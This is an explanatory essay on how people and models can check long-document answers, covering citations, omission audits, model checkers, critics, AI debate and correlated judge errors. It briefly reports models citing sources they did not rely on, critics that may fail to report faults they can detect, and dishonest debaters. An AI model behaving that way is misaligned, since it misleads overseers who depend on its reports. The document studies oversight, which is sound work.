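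Although each call was limited to 8,000 tokens, the small model did roughly as well on OOLONG questions as GPT-5.4, which read the full text in a million-token window. The small model scored 0.561 against GPT-5.4's 0.539 at 80,000 tokens and 0.470 against 0.479 at 320,000, but was clearly behind at 160,000, with 0.464 against 0.556. With 30 questions per length, the exact order means little. It is more informative that strategies learned from documents of at most 14,000 tokens still worked, with some losses, on texts more than twenty times as long.

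On the task of finding the most common words in a text, the model's score fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000 because it lost information when combining partial results. The most frequent value, like the median, is a holistic measure, meaning that it generally can't be computed from short summaries of the parts, so a tree of short partial results was a poor choice for this task.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) obtained similar results with recursive language models in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. They trained a model only on short tasks, and what it learned about splitting carried over to texts 2 to 64 times as long. The same model without a harness improved less on long texts. They then trained RLM-27B, a version of Qwen3.8-27B, to work in the recursive harness. On eight difficult tests, it scored 26.9% higher on average than the untrained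 version in the same harness and used about half as many tokens.

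## What can a person check when a model has read everything at once?

The best harness tested with GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86% of OOLONG questions correctly. Someone who needs a single answer can't tell from that figure whether theirs is right, so they have to check it. Part of the case for splitting texts has always been that people can check only small pieces.

### The argument for small units

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

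1. People can't read the whole corpus.
2. They can verify a claim only if its evidence is short enough to read.
3. A single-pass answer doesn't by itself show them that evidence.
4. People who oversee such answers therefore need checkable units.

The person checking a model's answer usually hasn't read the whole text, and nobody will read 5,000 complaints to confirm one count. But the readers who judged summaries of 26 new novels had already finished the books for pleasure, and a lawyer may know every document in a case.

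The second premise also seems right, but some claims have no short evidence. One passage can refute the claim that nobody saw the gardener take the brass key, but only the whole book can confirm it. Other claims depend on many small hints. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a summary that said the novel *Weyward* tells the interconnected stories of three women. The paper's software wrongly marked this claim as unsupported because the links between the women are subtle and spread through the book. Small units help little with claims like these, however the model read the text.

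The third premise holds only for an answer without references. Leike and colleagues assumed that judging a result is easier than producing it. They made an exception for yes-or-no questions, but expected the assumption to hold again if the user also asked for an explanation. A user can similarly ask a model that has read everything in one pass for the passage behind each claim.

The conclusion therefore still holds, but only for the units that people check. The model can read in much larger units. Suppose it reads all 190,000 tokens of the mystery novel at once and answers that the thief got into the study with a key the gardener had pocketed. It can split this answer into two claims and cite half a sentence from chunk 3 for the first and a paragraph from chunk 41 for the second. A person can check both in a minute. A harness can also read a text in tiny slices and return an answer without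 citations, which is as hard to check as a single-pass answer without them.

### How models produce citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to attach sources to an answer. In the simplest, the model writes the answer first, and software then searches for a passage to match each statement. A model can also write the citations together with the answer. Other systems choose the evidence before they write.

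Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, built a system of the last kind for summarising news articles:

1. A model lists the separate claims in each article and copies out the words that support each one.
2. Software searches the article for those words and records their position. If it finds no close match, it drops the claim.
3. Software groups matching claims from different articles, keeps all their positions and flags contradictions.
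4. A model writes the summary from a selection of these groups and ends every sentence with their labels.
5. Another model checks each sentence against the recorded passages. The system repairs or deletes sentences that fail.

The model copies words because models are bad at counting positions in a text. The search in step 2 guarantees that every citation leads to a real passage, but the passage may not support the sentence. The model may have misread the passage in step 1, or step 3 may have grouped two slightly different claims.

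Guan also tried adding the citations after the summary was written, with everything else unchanged. The share of citations that supported their sentences fell only from 84% to 79%, but 11% of sentences had no citation because the software found no good enough match.

This system also splits the source, and it costs about eight times as much as a single call. A cheaper option would be to have a model read everything at once and give an exact quotation with each claim, then have software look up the quotations in the source. Guan did not test that version, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the quotations alone.

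### How often the cited passage supports the claim

Researchers usually score citations on recall and precision. *SelfCite* (2025) explains that recall is the extent to which the cited text supports a statement, and precision is the share of the cited passages that support it. Suppose a model writes in a summary that the gardener took the key and burned the will, and cites one passage about the key and one about the weather. Recall is partial because neither passage mentions the burning, and precision is one half because the weather passage is irrelevant.

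Recent results vary widely. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with links. A model then judged whether each source was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

| Model | Link works | Source is on topic | Source supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
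| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will therefore nearly always find something that looks right. But the figures in the last column may be too low, because when a link came at the end of a passage, the software assigned it to all the earlier sentences without a link, including some it may not have been meant to cover.

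Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. All of these tests involve searching the open web, where a model has more chances to go wrong than with one fixed text. In Guan's test, which used fixed sets of news articles, human annotators found full support for 68% of the claims when a model wrote the summary directly and cited passages, and for 89% with the five-step system.

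Very short citations are easier to read, but *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) found that forcing models to cite single sentences made the citations less accurate, especially for larger models, while the answers stayed about as good. With single-sentence citations, a reader may have to find nine scattered sentences to check one statement, even though most of them turn out to be irrelevant. The paper did not measure how long people take to check citations, and it leaves open which citation length is best for them.

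### Was the passage really used?

A passage can support a claim even if the model never relied on it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. If a model uses only its training to answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then searches for a document to support that answer, its citation is correct but unfaithful. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

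*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with a stricter control. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from the model's own sentence into a passage it had not cited and ran the question again. In one case, the model correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

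This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on one based on web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained to search and answer correctly did no better overall. The copied words state part of the answer, so moving the citation is somewhat reasonable. Larger models may do it less often.

Correctness is enough for a person who checks every claim, because if the passage supports the claim, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more to someone who checks a few claims to infer how reliable the rest are, or who has to find out why the model made a mistake.

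A summary tree makes errors easier to locate because its intermediate summaries are the actual inputs to the next step. If a merged summary contains something that none of its inputs support, the error arose in that merge. Metropolitansky and Larson's software uses this to trace a claim. It has a model pick out the sentences that support or contradict the claim, first in the summaries that went into the final one, then in the texts those summaries condense, and so on down to the book. If a summary supports the claim but the text it condenses doesn't, the error probably entered when the model wrote that summary.

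A record of the texts given to the model at each step is useless for checking a single pass, because the only step's input was the entire book. A person could test a citation by removing the cited passage and asking again, roughly as the ContextCite method described in *SelfCite* does. But each test requires processing the book again. At $1.52 per run for the 190,000-token novel, testing 20 claims one by one would cost about $30. Even for the tree, the record doesn't show whether the model used the texts it was given or relied on its training instead.

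### Omissions

A reader can use citations to check the claims in an answer, but not to find what the answer leaves out. In medicine, omissions are more common than false statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patient records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 false statements. A reviewer can find false statements by checking each claim in the summary, but finding omissions requires going through the record and deciding which facts matter.

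A correct citation can hide an omission. If a summary of the mystery novel repeats the butler's lie about seeing the lawyer in the study, it can cite chunk 20, and a reader who checks that chunk will find support for the claim but not the confession in the next chunk. The same problem arises when news reports disagree, for instance about the death toll. In Guan's test, summaries that a model wrote directly included both sides of only 18% of such conflicts and usually gave one figure as if everyone agreed on it. The system that flagged contradictions before writing included both sides of 61%.

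One way to find omissions is to list what the source contains and check the summary against that list. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with a list of the facts in a medical consultation and a separate check of each fact against the doctor's note. This helped models that review notes find some of the omissions they had missed before. A person can use a summary tree in the same way, because its chunk summaries are a rough list of what the book contains. If each of the 47 summaries in the example is 200 words long, reading all 9,400 words takes about an hour. Anything in the chunk summaries but not in the final summary is a candidate omission.

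Lin and colleagues produced a shorter list by training a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences of a record doctors include in their own summaries. For a new patient, the model picks the 100 sentences most likely to matter, and a second model removes those that the AI summary already covers. Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked remaining sentences for each of 25 patients. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions. A person can check each sentence against the summary. The method depends on thousands of earlier expert summaries, which few other fields have, and it may overlook a fact that is important only in an unusual case.

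### When every step is correct and the answer is wrong

Some omissions look harmless in every unit. Suppose a company's sales fall by 2% in each of ten quarters, a total fall of about 18% ($0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$). A model that summarises the ten quarterly reports separately might fairly write "sales were little changed" for each one. The merged summary then says that sales were stable throughout, which is faithful to its ten inputs but misses the 18% fall.

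A reviewer who compares each report with its summary will find at most a minor detail missing, and one who compares the merged summary with its inputs will find nothing wrong. A model that reads all ten reports together has evidence of the whole decline, but if it still writes "stable", it can cite any of the reports and the passage will appear to support the claim. To find the error, a reviewer has to think to ask for the first and last sales figures, which requires reading only two short passages.

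The example also limits what a sampling audit can establish. Suppose a company has a model summarise 10,000 documents, and reviewers compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with their documents and find no errors. If a share $p$ of all the summaries contained an error, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the summaries contain an error, though nearly 100 of the 10,000 could still be wrong. This estimate assumes that the reviewers notice every error in their sample. If they notice only half, the limit rises to about 2%.

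Smaller chunks save people time here. At the reading speed of Wu and colleagues' labelers, 300 chunks take about 12 hours to read if each is 600 tokens, and about 85 hours if each is 4,096 tokens.

But the audit covers only the lowest level of the tree. All ten quarterly summaries would pass it, and it can't detect any other fact that matters only in combination. It also leaves out the steps where most errors seem to arise. Metropolitansky and Larson made new summary trees for 22 books and traced the false claims in the final summaries to their origin. Only 20% came from the lowest level of summaries, with 47% from the level above and 32% from the final merge. These shares are rough, since each run of the software traced only about 24 false claims and the tracing relied on a model. Still, an audit of a tree should include a separate sample of merges.

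In a citation audit, the number of claims to check depends on the length of the answer and doesn't grow with the corpus. If a summary has 20 cited claims, a person can check all of them instead of a sample.

### How people check in practice

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, showed 162 people answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. To check these answers, one group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had a model's explanation of why the answer was right.

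| Material | Time per answer | Correct judgements | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| Explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. The groups did not clearly differ in overall accuracy, but the people with explanations accepted far more wrong answers than the others did. They scored well overall because they accepted nearly every answer and most answers were right. The model was told to justify each answer, so a neutral explanation might have led people to accept fewer wrong ones.

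The paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time with no clear loss of accuracy. For answers that drew on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to the animal, people with the full text did better than those with explanations. They also scored higher than those with paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. These articles take a few minutes to read. Showing people passages from a book would save much more time but also leave out much more.

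More precise citations speed up checking further. In Guan's study, three annotators took 31 seconds per claim when the summary cited whole passages, 14 seconds when it cited shorter stretches of text, and 9 seconds with the five-step system, whose citations were shorter still. Guan did not plant errors to test whether the annotators missed more of them when they checked faster. There is some reason to worry, because *HoT* (2025) found that highlighting the evidence cut checking time by nearly 25% but also made people more likely to accept the answer.

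Most people don't check the references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students still clicked on or hovered over fewer than a quarter of each chatbot's references, and they were mostly satisfied with the answers. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found average click rates of 5.5% on links in good reports and 3.8% in poor ones in the usage logs of a scientific research tool.

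In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people trusted an answer more when it had citations, even random ones, but people who checked the citations trusted it less. Page design can help people check. According to the research reviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people often ignore links to other sites but engage more with evidence they can open within the answer.

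Nobody seems to have timed people checking the same answer with a summary tree, with citations and with the full text. The studies of citations favour short passages from the source. A tree puts several layers of model-written prose between the answer and the source, and Irons and colleagues' result with explanations is a reason to be careful about those layers. But a tree's summaries, unlike explanations, are not written to defend an answer, so people might read them more critically.

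### Can anyone check thousands of calls?

A person can't realistically read every step of a large harness run. One process Metropolitansky and Larson studied produced over 100,000 intermediate outputs. Checking them at one minute each would take 1,667 hours, or about 42 working weeks.

A reviewer can start from the final answer and follow only the claims it contains. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, did this for systems in which several models search the web, take notes and write a report. They used a separate step in which a model compared each sentence with only the text its writer had received, which is far less than hundreds of full web pages. For 76% of sentences, the checking model's verdict matched the one human annotators settled on.

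Errors were again more common in the steps that combine material. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of the extracts from single pages had a problem, compared with 62.0% of the summaries of all the pages that a search returned and 70.8% of the research notes written from those summaries. A missing or incomplete citation counted as a mistake, so many of the sentences marked as mistakes may have been true. Of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% arose with the main model, which assembles the report. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with the last step.

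Citations can become less reliable when a model runs for longer. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Revising a report can also undo earlier checks, so a person who has approved a draft has to check the revision again. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that when one research agent, Sonar, revised its drafts after reflecting on them, 68% of the new versions contained no citations.

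Tracing works badly when an answer depends on every record. If a harness reports that 1,204 of 5,000 complaints mention a fault, the evidence for that number is all 5,000 decisions. But the sampling audit works best in this case, because a short program combines the decisions and a programmer can read or rerun it. If the program is correct, only the decisions about single complaints can be wrong. If reviewers check 300 of the 5,000 at random and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the total is off by fewer than about 50. If a model answers "1,204" in a single pass, reviewers have nothing to sample unless it also lists its decision on every complaint.

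An error of 50 hardly matters for a count of 1,204. If the harness had found only 60 complaints about the fault, the reviewers could not tell from the same audit whether the true number was nearer 10 or 110. They could read all 60 to remove false matches, but they would need a much larger sample of the other 4,940 to find out how many the harness had missed.

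## Can other models do the checking instead?

A person reading one complaint a minute would need about two working weeks to read the 4,940 complaints that the harness did not count. A second model could read them in minutes. This is the most serious objection to the case for small units. If one model can read a whole corpus, another can check its answer against the same corpus, and nobody has to divide the evidence into pieces small enough for people to read.

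Other models can help in three ways with a case like the mystery novel summary, which repeats the butler's lie from chunk 20 that the lawyer was in the study and misses his confession in chunk 21.

- A checker reads the whole novel and labels the claim false.
- A critic tells a person that the claim rests on a lie and points to chunk 21. The person decides.
- Two debaters argue for and against the claim, quoting the novel to a judge who has not read it.

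### Checkers that read the whole book

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai et al., 2024) introduces NoCha, a test of whether models can verify claims about novels. People wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about novels they had read. There were 67 novels, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024. Each pair has a true and a false claim about the same thing. In a sample pair from NoCha's website, the true claim is that a character can't work out what sort of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the "key" is a cure for a poison.

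Each model received a whole book and one claim at a time, and scored a point only if it correctly labelled both the true and the false claim in a pair. A model that labels every claim false gets half of the single claims right but none of the pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to label claims false, getting 83.5% of the false claims right and 55.3% of the true ones. Pairs also expose contradictions. One model found early hints of how a murder victim would die when it checked the true claim, then stated that there were none when it checked the false one.

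The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of pairs of claims right, where guessing would get 25%. On single claims, it was right about 77% of the time. This was still well below the 97.4% rate at which other readers of the same books agreed with the labels in a sample of single claims.

For 121 pairs, readers also noted how much of the book a person would need to read to judge each one. The last column combines the results of the commercial models.

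| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% |

The first row covers only 15 pairs, so its score is rough. Still, the order of the scores is discouraging for automated checking, because the models did worst on claims that no single citation can settle, and people most need a checker for those.

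Some checkers also did worse when given irrelevant text. On collections of short stories, Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 points lower when given the whole collection than when given only the relevant story, while the Gemini models' scores hardly changed. Checkers also gave wrong reasons for correct labels. When three of the researchers read the explanations behind correct labels for books they knew, they found mistakes in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations, 22% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. One of GPT-4o's explanations quoted a sentence that isn't in the book.

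These are old models. By February 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview led NoCha with 67.4%, according to *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025). In more recent tests of related skills, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 79.6% of questions about full-length novels (*SagaScale*, 2026), and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 66.7% on long online discussions (*LongSocialBench*, 2026). The leading models of late 2026 are newer still and probably check claims about novels much better than GPT-4o did, but it is unclear how close they come to people who have read the book.

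*CLIPPER* also shows why it matters which test a checker has passed. Its researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on claims that another model had written from chapter outlines. The trained model's score on new claims of that kind rose from 27.9% to 76.0%, but its score on NoCha rose only from 16.5% to 32.2%. The researchers think this is because readers wrote NoCha's claims and included details that outlines often omit. A checker that compares a final summary with the chunk summaries below it would likewise miss details that the chunk summaries omit.

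A checker can also combine small and large units. The system in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) first compares each claim with separate chunks. A judge model then reads the full text and selects the evidence again, using the earlier result only as a hint about where to look. For the claim about the lawyer, the first step would find support in chunk 20, and the second could reverse that result based on the confession in chunk 21.

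### What a checker's errors cost

In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the best of several small open models disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of summary sentences. Suppose a checker is wrong about 10% of claims, and 20 of 1,000 claims in a set of summaries are false. It will flag 18 of the false claims, but also 98 of the 980 true ones. A person then has to review 116 claims instead of 1,000, and will want to see a short passage for each. Two of the 884 claims that pass are false, so the error rate among them is about 0.2%, down from 2% in the full set.

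That calculation assumes that the checker is equally good at catching all kinds of error, which is unlikely. *FACTWASH* (2026) tested model judges on short notes that turn hearsay into fact, as a summary might turn "the butler says he saw the lawyer" into "the lawyer was there". On realistic notes, a model judge missed 14 of the 20 notes that a person had marked as misleading. Its explanations show that it checked whether the core claim had survived the rewriting, which it had in these notes. A larger model did better but still missed some. Different instructions might help.

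### Critics

A model that criticizes text doesn't have to be right every time, because a person reviews its criticisms. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to criticize summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the summary should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game.

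In the main experiment, people looked for faults in summaries of passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, up to about ten pages. Those who also saw eight criticisms by the model found about 50% more faults than those who didn't, and took only slightly longer.

Saunders and colleagues also asked writers to plant a fault in a summary and describe it, because people shown a list of criticisms might accept bad ones. People found the planted fault 45% of the time with the model's criticisms and 27% of the time without them. The writers judged about the same share of all reported faults valid in both groups (71% and 73%).

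Most of the model's criticisms concerned missing content, so critics can help find omissions, which citations don't reveal. But people missed more than half of the planted faults even with help, in texts short enough to read in full. Saunders and colleagues found signs that models could recognise a poor summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and larger models did not clearly close that gap. A critic may therefore fail to report a fault that it could detect.

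Critics work best when a short excerpt can prove the fault. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) gives the example of a 50-page proof. Verifying the whole proof is hard, but if a critic alleges an error in one step, a reader only has to check whether that step follows from the one before. The paper acknowledges that some fields have no such short demonstrations. Evaluating summaries is partly one of these fields, since "this misses the point of the book" is a fair criticism that no passage can prove.

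### Debate over a hidden text

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If it works, a debater does best by telling the truth, because its opponent will expose any lie.

Researchers have tested this mostly with questions about science fiction stories of 5,000 to 8,000 tokens. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), skilled writers wrote one argument for each answer, with quotations from the story. The judges had 90 seconds, during which they could also scan the whole story. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy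 further.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, on the suspicion that debate needs rebuttals. Judges, who again had limited time with the story, answered correctly about 72% of the time with arguments and 75% with quotations alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Two later studies completely hid the story from the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited most of their debaters from a university debating team and also tried GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4 Turbo as the debater. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. In both studies, software marked quotations that matched the story exactly. The table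 compares debate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The first two rows are from 2023 and the last two from 2024.

| Debaters or adviser | Judges | Correct with two debaters | Correct with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 76% | 54% |

Without help, the human judges in the 2024 study were right 60% of the time, and the model judges were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. In the 2023 study, judges of debates between people saw only 3.5% of the story on average.

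GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did and often repeated itself. The stronger debaters of 2024 helped judges more, and judges reached the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate because it made wrong answers more convincing. In the 2023 study, 52% of the judges' mistakes with a human adviser involved important evidence the adviser had withheld.

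### Why the later results are better

Michael and colleagues list three differences between their test and the earlier ones. Their debates could always go on for another round, so a debater always had a chance to reply to a false statement. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also could not read the story, whereas the earlier judges could skim it and ignore the arguments.

The third is probably the most important. Khan and colleagues fixed the length of debates at three rounds. They found that judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than those who couldn't, but debate still helped.

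The studies also used different baselines for debate. In 2022, judges who saw no arguments still had quotations selected for both answers, while in the later studies, judges who had no debate heard only one side. So the early studies tested whether argument adds anything to well-chosen evidence, and the later ones tested the combined effect of argument and evidence from both sides. All four results are consistent with most of the benefit coming from quotations chosen by opponents. If so, a user could get much of that benefit by asking one model for the best passages against its own answer, though a model that tends to defend its answer may choose them badly.

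Most users today are in the weaker position of hearing from only one model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept that model's answer is like a judge with a single adviser. An ordinary model is right far more often than an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time, but the user still hears no opposing argument.

### Newer debates and larger collections

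*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to win debates over hidden stories and found a small but significant gain in the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used judges who could see the whole problem, so it offers little evidence about hidden texts. It cites a study of four games in which debate did better than other methods of oversight. In that study, every method did worse as the gap between judge and debaters widened.

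People may still be better judges than some models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Developers should therefore test a model before replacing a human judge with it.

The closest test for collections of documents is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judged claims about COVID-19 without access to the scientific articles behind them, much like someone who asks a model about a large literature. But it tested single claims, many of which one good article might settle. Khan and colleagues left open whether debate would work when debaters have to draw on much more evidence.

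Some disputes are harder to present when they concern a collection of documents. Michael and colleagues note that knowledge drawn from many examples may not fit into a few short quotations. Two figures are enough to show that sales fell over ten quarterly reports, but showing that a company's customers have gradually become angrier takes more than two quotations.

### The small unit at the end of a debate

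Two debaters can narrow down a dispute about a count, even though the evidence for it is every complaint. Suppose each has recorded a decision on every complaint, and one says that 1,204 of the 5,000 mention the fault while the other says 1,190.

1. They compare their subtotals for the first 2,500 complaints and the last 2,500. Since the totals differ, at least one pair of subtotals must differ as well.
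2. They take a half on which they disagree and split it again.
3. After at most 13 splits, they reach a single complaint that one of them counted and the other did not.
4. The judge reads that complaint.

The judge has read one complaint instead of 5,000, and what the judge learns from it depends on the rules. Under the original proposal, a debater caught in a falsehood loses the whole debate, so both have a strong reason to be careful. But an honest debater can easily make one mistake in 5,000 decisions, and the judge may then reject the better total. The judge could instead read every complaint on which the two lists differ, which might be 14 or several hundred.

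In the study, the debate begins with a whole novel and ends with half a page in which the butler confesses. The models do nearly all the reading, but the person judging still needs a short passage and a guarantee that the quotation is real. Khan and colleagues say their results depend on verified quotations, because without them the dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. Debate therefore moves the checkable unit from the start of the process to the end, and removes it only if a model is also the judge.

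### When the models agree

If a model judges, or if a checker's approval is final, no person reads any of the evidence. The user relies on the models not making the same mistakes. Suppose the reader and the checker are each wrong about 10% of true-or-false claims. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about 1% of claims. If the correlation between their mistakes is $\rho$, and each has an error rate of $p$, the share becomes

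$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $\rho = 0.21$, both models are wrong on 2.9% of claims, almost three times as many as if their errors were independent. Among the claims on which they agree, 3.4% are wrong instead of 1.2%.

The value of 0.21 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured the average correlation between the errors of ten model judges. They conclude that the ten were worth about as much as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for averages of correlated measurements gives the same result:

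$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21}\approx 3.5$$

Because language model judges share some errors, adding more of them can't raise the effective number of independent judges above $1/\rho$, or about 4.8, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. In up to 28% of the comparisons studied between two systems, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better when the evidence did not support that.

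Using more accurate models as checkers may not help, because their errors may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of this. A different kind of judge may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to grade answers, and both tended to make errors on the same cases. Some of these apparent errors may be cases on which the human graders disagreed.

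None of these measurements used whole books. Long texts could make things worse, because many models overemphasise the ending, so a checker might overlook the same event in the middle as the model it checks. A checker that reads the novel in chunks might help, since it has no long middle to overlook and its mistakes may differ from those of a single pass, even if the same model does both. That would be a reason to split a text even when splitting gives no better answer, but it needs testing.

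### When an average is good enough

Not every answer needs a check. People use thermometers and search engines without verifying each result because they know roughly how reliable these are. A company can measure its system's reliability by giving it 500 questions with known answers. If the system gets 475 right, its accuracy on such questions is probably between 93% and 97%. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing model judges on a small set of trusted examples, both to measure their accuracy and to find the mistakes they share.

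Whether checking by other models is enough depends on what a mistake costs. If a person who earns $30 an hour takes 30 seconds to check an answer, the check costs 25 cents. If 5% of answers are wrong and the person catches every error, each error found costs $5 in checking. A mistake in tagging complaints by topic or recommending a novel probably costs less than $5, so having a person check every answer wastes money. A mistake in a court filing or a patient's record costs far more, and the person affected also has a claim to know whether that particular answer is right.

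The measured average applies only to similar questions about similar texts. On NoCha, the commercial models got 56.4% of pairs right for historical novels but only 38.8% for fantasy and other speculative fiction, so a library that had tested a checker on historical novels would have trusted it too much on speculative fiction. Someone also has to produce the known answers. Karpinska and colleagues paid $3,330 for their 1,001 pairs, and kept the cost down by recruiting people who had already read the books.
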